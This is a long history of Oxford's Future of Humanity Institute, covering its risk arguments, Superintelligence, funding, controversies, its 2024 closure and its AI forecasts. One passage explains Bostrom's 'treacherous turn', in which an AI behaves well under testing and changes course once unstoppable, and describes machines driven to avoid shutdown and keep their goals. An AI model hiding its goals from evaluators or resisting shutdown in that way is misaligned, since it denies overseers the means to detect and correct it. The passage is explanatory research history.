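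FHI's researchers had better ways than a poll to assess some speculative dangers. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. It could create a black hole or a strangelet, a lump of exotic matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. It could also trigger vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm.

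Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the selection effect from Bostrom's thesis weakened this reassurance. Even if such disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observer would live in a region that had escaped them.

They got round the problem by looking at when the Earth formed. If disasters strike a region at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that it is still untouched after t years is:

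exp(−t/τ)

Suppose τ, the average time before a disaster destroys a given region of space, is a billion years. A region is then about 60 times as likely to last until 5 billion years after the Big Bang as to last until the Earth formed, at 9.1 billion years. Nearly all observers would therefore live on planets that formed earlier than ours. From estimates of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. The relevant collisions happen in nature at least a thousand times as often as in colliders, so the risk from colliders is below one in a trillion per year.

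*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identifies an error in the first version of the argument. If a disaster can only destroy a planet that already exists, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of surviving any given period, so the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence of how likely the disaster is. The argument works only for disasters that could have ruined the region before the planet formed. Vacuum decay is one, and the extended version needs the dates only for it. For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the other planets are still there after 4.6 billion years. The revised argument seems sound, but it does not apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases, which have no natural counterpart.

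Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the same idea to volcanoes, asteroids and similar dangers in 2010, and called the effect the "anthropic shadow". A simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows how it works. Let P be the chance that a huge eruption occurs at a critical point in human evolution, and Q the chance that our ancestors survive it. Among worlds where people exist to study the past, the share with an eruption in their record is:

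P × Q / (P × Q + 1 − P)

Suppose 1,000 Earth-like planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption (P) and a 10% chance that intelligent life survives one (Q). The eruption happens on 500 of them, and intelligent life survives on 50. It also appears on the 500 planets that had no eruption. Only 50 of the 550 intelligent species find traces of an eruption, so if they took their records at face value, they would estimate P at 9% instead of 50%.

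| Chance of surviving an eruption | Share of survivors who find traces of one (true chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

The record is therefore least reliable for the worst disasters. One remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as craters on the Moon. The correction is also disputed. If your own existence is evidence that observers are common, which Bostrom denies, it is also evidence against a world that usually kills them. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, much as they do in the doomsday argument.

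In a 2019 FHI paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the total risk of human extinction from natural causes. They noted that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. That rate is only 0.7% per century, so if the survey's 19% is even roughly right, nearly all of the danger comes from people.

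### When the argument itself may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke about the laboratory's new Large Hadron Collider at the 2008 conference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Two days later, Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg gave a talk explaining why nobody should be that confident.

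An expert's calculation gives the chance of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The chance that matters is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does contain one, you still think the disaster has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

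Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important.

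If the report puts the risk at one in a billion, a flaw in its argument could mean that the risk is much higher, but there is hardly any room for it to be lower. With an estimate of 50%, a flaw could just as easily mean either. Under the formula, a second argument for the same conclusion can still help show safety. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the two fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice, two arguments that rely on the same physics may well fail together.

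The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If somebody found an error in a proof that a new toaster could not destroy the Earth, hardly anyone would put the chance of it doing so at one in a thousand. For a collider, a figure like one in ten billion may be more reasonable. Multiplied by a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, this gives a risk of 10⁻¹³, which is tiny but still 10²⁷ times Mangano's figure.

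The correction matters very little when the estimate is high. A small chance of error might change a 10% risk to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar distinction when it argues that worry about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories independently discover how to make a dangerous virus, and each has to decide whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each has a 10% chance of misjudging this. Only one has to make the mistake for everyone to suffer, so the chance that the method gets out is:

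1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With twenty laboratories, the probability is 88%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It applies whenever any one member of a group can act for the whole group, even if every member means well.

They recommended a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own judgement alone. If the five laboratories voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to be wrong for the group to make the wrong decision, and the risk would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. This assumes that they make their mistakes independently, which would not be true if they shared a false belief and all voted the same way.

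The principle can also suppress people who are right, such as a scientist who wants to warn the public about a real danger that no one else in the group sees. And by the same arithmetic, a group in which any member can stop an action will often block good ones. FHI named a meeting room after Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet submarine officer who vetoed the use of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A veto suits decisions like his, where acting by mistake would be far worse than wrongly holding back.

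### How a chapter became "Superintelligence"

The AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk grew into a separate book. In January 2011 FHI circulated an early manuscript at its first conference on AI, where speakers included Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind. An FHI study group discussed the drafts, and FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety.

*Superintelligence* came out in 2014. It brought together a good deal of earlier work, including Hanson's history of growth, the brain emulation roadmap and the embryo selection estimate that Bostrom had made with Shulman. Its account of takeoff rests on a simple formula:

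rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises as quickly, much as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. Bostrom thought a takeoff was more likely to last between minutes and a few years than to last decades, and that a fast one could give a single project enough of a lead to control the future.

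Bostrom then asked what a superintelligence would want, and turned two points from his paperclip paper into general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give a machine reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off, and keep its goals unchanged. Together they imply that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would probably be dangerous by default.

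Testing might not reveal that a machine has bad goals, because such a machine would have reason to behave well while it was weak and change course once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". Instructions are also hard to write. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. Bostrom thought that limiting what a superintelligence could do would work only for a while, and preferred to have it figure out what people would want if they had thought more carefully.

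Bill Gates and Elon Musk publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Derek Parfit reportedly called it a "work of importance", and Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at FHI, disagreed with the book's picture of AI as a single agent with goals. In a 2019 report he argued that companies would get most of the benefits from many separate AI services, each with a limited task. Seth Baum, who runs another institute that studies catastrophic risk, told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than one that takes over, though he thought it harsh to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake. These objections are strongest against the prediction that one machine will take over. A company can still give a service long tasks and wide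 powers, which makes the service much more like the agent Bostrom described.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objected that researchers were treating a political problem as a technical one. He imagined that they had solved the technical part, so that AI served the firms that used it. Competition would then favour the fastest-growing firms, which would pay workers, and eventually even shareholders, as little as possible. Bostrom had suggested that even a tiny share of an enormously rich economy would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that such a share would not help if food stayed scarce and its price rose with everyone else's wealth. He is right that control over AI does not settle who benefits, but his scenario assumes that someone has already solved the technical problem Bostrom raised.

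### Money and people

FHI's income changed completely after *Superintelligence*. Sandberg lists these grants and donations:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
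| Future of Life Institute, for AI safety | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | Mid-2010s | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Martin's original support came to less than £200,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was ten times the total for those first seven years, and the donation behind it was the largest that Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna fund Open Philanthropy. Amlin had paid FHI to study whether insurers who all used the same models might all fail together, whereas Open Philanthropy let the researchers choose their own questions. But FHI left much of the money unspent because the faculty was slow to process appointments and later froze hiring.

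FHI's growing budget paid for people who took its ideas to other institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). From 2018, a two-year scheme for young researchers trained others who went on to work in think tanks and government.

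Some people from FHI went to AI laboratories. Ough credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Every major language model came to depend on it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop, and later co-founded Anthropic.

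By 2015 FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the two ran a policy project together. In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, where staff from several effective altruist organisations ate lunch in the same room.

Ord had worked in both groups, and his book *The Precipice* (2020) did most to explain existential risk to effective altruists and the wider public. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. This included one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in ten thousand for all natural risks together. These are Ord's own judgements, and he did not calculate the AI figure. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted the book at the United Nations in 2021.

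### Measuring the influence

In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched the text of 270 publications on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. The name "Bostrom" appears in 71 of them, or 26.6% excluding Bostrom's own papers. That is more than the inventor Ray Kurzweil (18.5%) or Yudkowsky (13.0%), but less than the philosopher Peter Singer (39.6%). The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov also appears in 71.

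Harris did not check each result by hand, and a name search counts authors who mention Bostrom in passing or disagree with him along with those who build on his work. Harris also found that transhumanist writers had little direct influence on this research for many years, although others cited them often. The phrase "effective altruism" appears in only seven of the publications. So the 26.6% is good evidence that Bostrom became well known in the field, but not that he influenced its conclusions.

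Vocabulary is another possible measure. Sandberg lists concepts that he says began at FHI and are now almost commonplace, such as existential risk, astronomical waste and information hazards (true information that can cause harm). But Bostrom published the first two before FHI existed, so their success reflects his influence more than the institute's. The growth of other institutions is probably better evidence. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* addresses an "Existential Risk Studies community" and names four institutes that belong to it, of which only FHI existed in 2005.

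### What would have happened without FHI

Much of this would have happened anyway. By 2005 Bostrom had already published his first papers on existential risk, and the astronomer Martin Rees had written a popular book on how humanity might destroy itself. Yudkowsky's institute, which he had helped set up in 2000 to speed up AI development, was starting to focus on its dangers. Rapid progress in machine learning would eventually have forced governments and companies to think about AI. Ough also thinks the world would still have invented AI governance, but more slowly and with fewer trained people.

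FHI's main contribution was probably to give a few unusual researchers secure jobs and an affiliation with a famous university, some ten years before most funders were interested. Without it, Bostrom might have become an ordinary philosophy lecturer with little time for a book like *Superintelligence*, and Sandberg and Drexler would have struggled to find any post that suited them. It seems reasonable to guess that AI safety would have developed a few years later. That delay could have mattered a lot, since the field was tiny when large language models arrived.

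The influence may not all have been good. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the power of such AI so vividly that he may have encouraged people to build it, as Ough suggests in the case of Altman. Altman and Musk had both praised the book before they helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. They wanted a safer alternative to leaving AI to one company, but OpenAI also became a strong competitor in the kind of race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had warned about in 2013.

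## Criticism and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2021 to 2026

By 2021 the study of existential risk had rich donors and the attention of governments, and some people working on it thought it needed more scrutiny. Two of them were Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at its sister institute in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) agreed that human extinction deserves serious study, but argued that the usual way of studying it was biased and might even be dangerous.

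### "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the more well-being in the universe, the better) and a strong form of longtermism, and they trace it mainly to Bostrom's early papers. By May 2021, his 2002 and 2013 papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different approach to the subject had 24.

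Cremer and Kemp first object to what Bostrom counts as a catastrophe. Because he includes permanent stagnation, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. They think few people would accept this. They point out that only 23.6% of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and that 90% of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association were men. These figures show that the premises are unusual, but not that they are false.

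Ord had tried to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He wanted humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a long time deciding what future it wanted. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell whether we are safe until we know which futures would be a loss. Ord regards a permanent return to life without farming as a disaster, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not. They therefore want researchers to estimate the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from judging which futures are best. Journalists already misreport Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, when it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

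This seems a good suggestion, and many of the field's practical conclusions would still hold if it were adopted. For example, Shulman's argument that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes is based only on the lives of people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp also think the field spends too much time on a short list of hazards and too little on what makes societies vulnerable to them. For example, cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might be fairly safe in itself. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for years, temperatures would rise very quickly, just when the survivors were least able to cope. Someone who studied the spraying and the war separately could miss the worst danger.

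They want more attention paid to the companies, armies and governments that produce dangerous technology. Ough gives the example of factory farms, whose owners keep the profits while everyone shares the risk of a new disease. Better protective equipment would help in a pandemic, but it would not change how the farms operate. According to Ough, the usual reply at FHI was that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute. FHI did pay some attention to vulnerability. Sandberg lists a 2020 paper he co-wrote on prevention, response and resilience, and he joined the board of ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

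The third complaint is that some proposed remedies are dangerous. In his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation by default, such as a nuclear weapon that almost anyone could make. He suggested that preventing this destruction might require constant surveillance. Everyone could wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones if it showed someone building a weapon.

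Cremer and Kemp worry that future dictators would find surveillance of everyone very useful. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency, and the United States responded to the threat of nuclear war by giving one person, the president, the power to launch its weapons. Cremer and Kemp would rather ban dangerous technologies than watch everybody. They cite as an encouraging example the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War.

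Bostrom's defenders can reply that he was asking what would follow if such a technology existed, and did not claim that this would settle whether surveillance was worth the danger. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published the paper in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk. They are right that readers could take it as advice. But the ban they propose has a similar difficulty, because enforcing it against something people can make at home would also need much inspection. Weather weapons were easier to give up because they had never been very useful.

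Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to debate and approve any major policy against these risks. They cite research suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. They also think voters would never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of an interstellar civilisation. They are probably right about this, and requiring public approval is a sensible protection against the stranger results of multiplying small chances by huge numbers. It does less to protect future generations, who can't vote, and elected governments built many of the nuclear weapons that Cremer and Kemp fear.

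### Bostrom's 1996 email

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom wrote in a discussion on the Extropians list about offensive ways of speaking that he liked blunt statements, provided they were true. His example was the claim that black people are more stupid than white people, and he added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He based the claim on what he had read about average IQ, and said that he did not dislike black people or think anyone should treat them badly. He then said that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and wrote out what they would hear, using a racist slur. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

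Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once supported longtermism but now criticised it, found the email about 26 years later. When Bostrom learned that it was likely to become public, he released it himself on 9 January 2023 with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter. "I completely repudiate this disgusting email," Bostrom wrote. He said it was deeply unfair that unequal access to education, food and health care led to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He also said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to such differences between groups.

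Many people found the apology inadequate, including some at FHI. One former staff member told Ough it was "insensitive". Critics often objected that Bostrom had rejected the slur and the tone of the email without clearly saying that its claim about race was wrong. His defenders thought a philosopher was entitled to leave a question about genetics to geneticists. But Bostrom had made a claim about it himself in 1996, so readers had good reason to want a plain answer. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics.

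Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. According to Ough, a university representative told Bostrom in August 2023 that the university did not think he was a racist or had racist opinions, and that it considered his apology sincere. He then returned to his duties. The university's judgement did not cover whether the apology had gone far enough.

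### Controversies over Hanson's writing

Hanson drew criticism for public posts that he continued to defend. The best known appeared on Overcoming Bias in April 2018, a few days after a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto and killed ten people. The driver had praised "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sex. Hanson asked why people who want to redistribute income show so little interest in the unequal distribution of sex, and noted that people with little sex could also organise and at least hint at violence to get what they wanted.

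Critics thought the post treated women as a resource to share out and took a murderer's grievance far too seriously. Jordan Weissmann asked in Slate whether Hanson was America's creepiest economist. Hanson replied that he had compared two kinds of inequality without recommending a policy, and that redistribution need not involve force, since a government could, for instance, pay people compensation or encourage monogamy. The comparison is still poor in an important respect, because the state can tax someone's income and give it to a stranger, but sex requires another person's consent. Compensation would avoid this problem by redistributing money instead of sex.

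Weissmann also brought up a 2010 post in which Hanson asked why the law punishes rape so much more severely than deceiving a husband about who fathered his wife's child. For the comparison, Hanson imagined a rape that left the victim with no injury and no memory of it. Many readers found this appalling because it left out most of what makes rape terrible and treated the violation itself as a minor part of the harm. Hanson said in his defence that he took the seriousness of rape for granted and wanted people to take the deception more seriously.

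In 2020 an effective altruist group in Munich cancelled Hanson's online talk on an unrelated legal subject because of this history. Some effective altruists thought the group was right to care about who would feel welcome. Others thought a movement that needs unusual ideas should not punish people for having them. Hanson's habit of comparing things that others keep apart has also produced some of his best work, including his ideas about betting and science. But he has sometimes shown little interest in whether his comparisons, however original, are careless about the people they describe.

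### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued more broadly that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, grew out of a group of related beliefs that they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman AI will soon transform the world), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and transforming humanity), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They invented the term while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

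*The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the paper's claim that the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence come from the eugenics movement. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Supporters of the first tried to stop people they considered unfit from having children. The second began in the 1990s, when biotechnology seemed to make it possible to improve people within a generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

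Transhumanism has historical links to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaia notes. Six years after writing the email, Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures" in his 2002 list of existential risks. This is the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people might have more children and gradually lower the ability of the whole species. He did not think it was urgent, because IQ scores had been rising and he expected genetic engineering to arrive long before such a slow process could matter.

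In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts that the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will soon change everything and that minds descended from ours could spread across space. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections that a medieval peasant would find remarkable. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

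Torres also fears that longtermists would harm living people for the sake of a distant paradise. Brennan replies that philosophers of every kind discuss horrible choices, and that Torres has found little evidence that longtermists act on such discussions. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Brennan is mostly right but understates the importance of values. Someone who gives little weight to people who may never exist has less reason to prioritize a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction over malaria.

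An idea with roots in eugenics can still be sound. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, and scientists rightly go on using his statistics. The Extropians also distrusted governments, which carried out the worst abuses of the first wave of eugenics, and Sandberg's case for changing one's body depends on a disabled person's right to refuse a cure. The critique is much more convincing about particular proposals, such as choosing embryos for intelligence, than about a movement that began by paying for malaria nets. Even then, people need to argue about the proposal itself, because its history can't show whether it would do harm.

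### Superintelligence as a bid for power

Other critics focus more on who benefits from these ideas now than on where they came from. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that dreams of space colonies, immortality and godlike AI are scientifically weak and give technology billionaires a noble-sounding excuse for gathering money and power. In a related essay in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argued that talk of superintelligence is a way for a small group to claim authority over everyone's future.

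Some evidence supports the critics. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and other companies revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. A company that says it is about to build the most powerful technology in history can attract investors and ask governments to treat it as indispensable. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) edited the issue of First Monday that contains the TESCREAL paper. Their *Introduction for the special issue* argues that a few wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in the field's main publications.

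The argument is stronger against companies than against the people who warned about superintelligence before there was money in it. Bostrom published his paperclip example twelve years before OpenAI was founded. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. Andreessen describes technology as a source of moral progress and "the glory of human ambition", while DAIR wants people to judge each technology by its political and social setting. MIRI expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe and thinks nobody should build AGI, a view that is of little use to a company hoping to sell it.

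A claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. If a drug company says that a disease is dangerous, we should check the evidence with extra care, but we can't conclude that the disease is harmless. The same applies to forecasts about AI, and recent rapid progress makes it hard to dismiss them all as advertising. But the critics have a good point about the remedies. If superintelligence is as powerful as Bostrom thought, it matters a great deal who controls it, and the people who understand it best may also have the most to gain from controlling it.

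### How FHI lost its place at Oxford

FHI's dispute with Oxford was mostly administrative. In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, although FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions. Former staff told Ough that they believed the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. They also said relations had worsened after a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

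FHI's researchers had long complained about delays. They invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Some delays had more serious consequences. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered money to extend it worldwide. The university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

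The faculty had grounds for complaint too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's system. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also describes a phone card that FHI bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the bill every month. These were small offences, but FHI had become larger than the faculty responsible for it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. It also didn't share the faculty's emphasis on papers in prestigious journals, and valued ideas that might change the world wherever they appeared.

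FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence. According to staff, this annoyed the university. Then in August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought Cotton-Barratt meant well, but said the letter "set us back administratively by about a year".

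The freeze gradually shrank FHI, which usually hired people for two or three years and could now seldom replace them. By June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size. That summer many people at Trajan House were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. His company collapsed later that year, and the revelation of his fraud damaged the reputation of people associated with effective altruism. Bostrom's suspension a few months later left FHI without a director for much of 2023.

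To save the institute, senior staff considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also discussed a move to the physics faculty, and some suspected the philosophers of blocking it. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

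In his history of the institute, Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he admits that FHI put too little work into university politics, misjudged several times how its messages would come across, and kept the informal habits of a small group after it had become a large one. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

The university has said very little about the closure. In a statement, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged FHI's contribution to a new field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. According to Bostrom, whom Oxford has not contradicted, the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision.

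The freeze began before Cotton-Barratt's letter, Bankman-Fried's collapse and the publication of the email, so none of them can have started the conflict, though any of them might have made the university less willing to rescue FHI. The faculty ended the contracts after the investigation had cleared Bostrom. This fits the university's account but doesn't prove it, since an institution can clear someone and still want to avoid more bad publicity. Only Oxford's internal records could show how much each factor mattered, and Oxford has not published them.

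It is also hard to tell whether the faculty disliked FHI's subject or only the institute itself. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional way, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the philosophy faculty, with an entirely different staff, and promised "big-picture thinking" about the future.

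## Their forecasts compared with AI progress up to December 2026

FHI closed in the middle of the AI boom that its members had been predicting, in various forms, since the 1990s. By the end of 2026, some of their forecasts had reached their target dates, and others were close enough to judge provisionally.

### Bostrom's 1998 forecast

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033. He first estimated when computers would match the raw power of a human brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second, of 5 bits each, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at only 10¹⁴ by working out how much computing a robot needs to do the job of the retina and scaling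 that up to the whole brain.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 could do 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. It would take about six doublings to reach the lower figure and sixteen to reach the higher one. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take 12 to 18 months:

| Estimate of the brain's power | Operations per second | Bostrom's forecast | First supercomputer to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
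| Scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L, by 2005 |
| Every neuron simulated separately | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | Summit, 2018 |

Both dates fell inside his ranges, which is impressive, especially since he thought the trend in computing power would be of little use for forecasting the years after 2012.

Bostrom's forecasts about software were less accurate. He expected engineers to copy the brain's learning methods, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand them well enough by about 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by adjusting each connection according to its share of the error, would work for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Companies now use backpropagation to train language models with many billions of connections, and nobody needed to find out how the brain learns. But he was right to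 prefer systems that learn for themselves and to have little faith in Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules by hand. He also foresaw that one AI could acquire another's skills by copying its connection strengths, without repeating the training.

Bostrom's explanation of why AI had disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s has also held up well. He argued that researchers had been using computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, so their failures were weak evidence of what would happen with better ones.

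Bostrom's main forecast, of superintelligence by 2033, is still open. His definition requires a machine to far outperform the best people at almost everything, including wisdom and social skills, and no AI system does that yet. He also meant the forecast less firmly than people sometimes assume. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, an estimate that now looks cautious.

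The transhumanists' forecasts about biology and nanotechnology look much worse. In 1995 seven Extropians, including Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened or seems close. Bostrom made a similar mistake in 2002, when he ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above AI as a risk.

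### Hanson's survey of AI researchers

Hanson estimated how far away AI was by asking experienced researchers how far their own fields had come. In 2012 he attended a conference on probability in AI, 21 years after presenting his first paper on the subject. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his old field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. Several colleagues roughly agreed. He went on collecting answers until 2017, including these:

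| Researcher | Field | Progress in 20 years | Was it speeding up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogies | 5% | No |
| Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | No |
| Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | No answer recorded |
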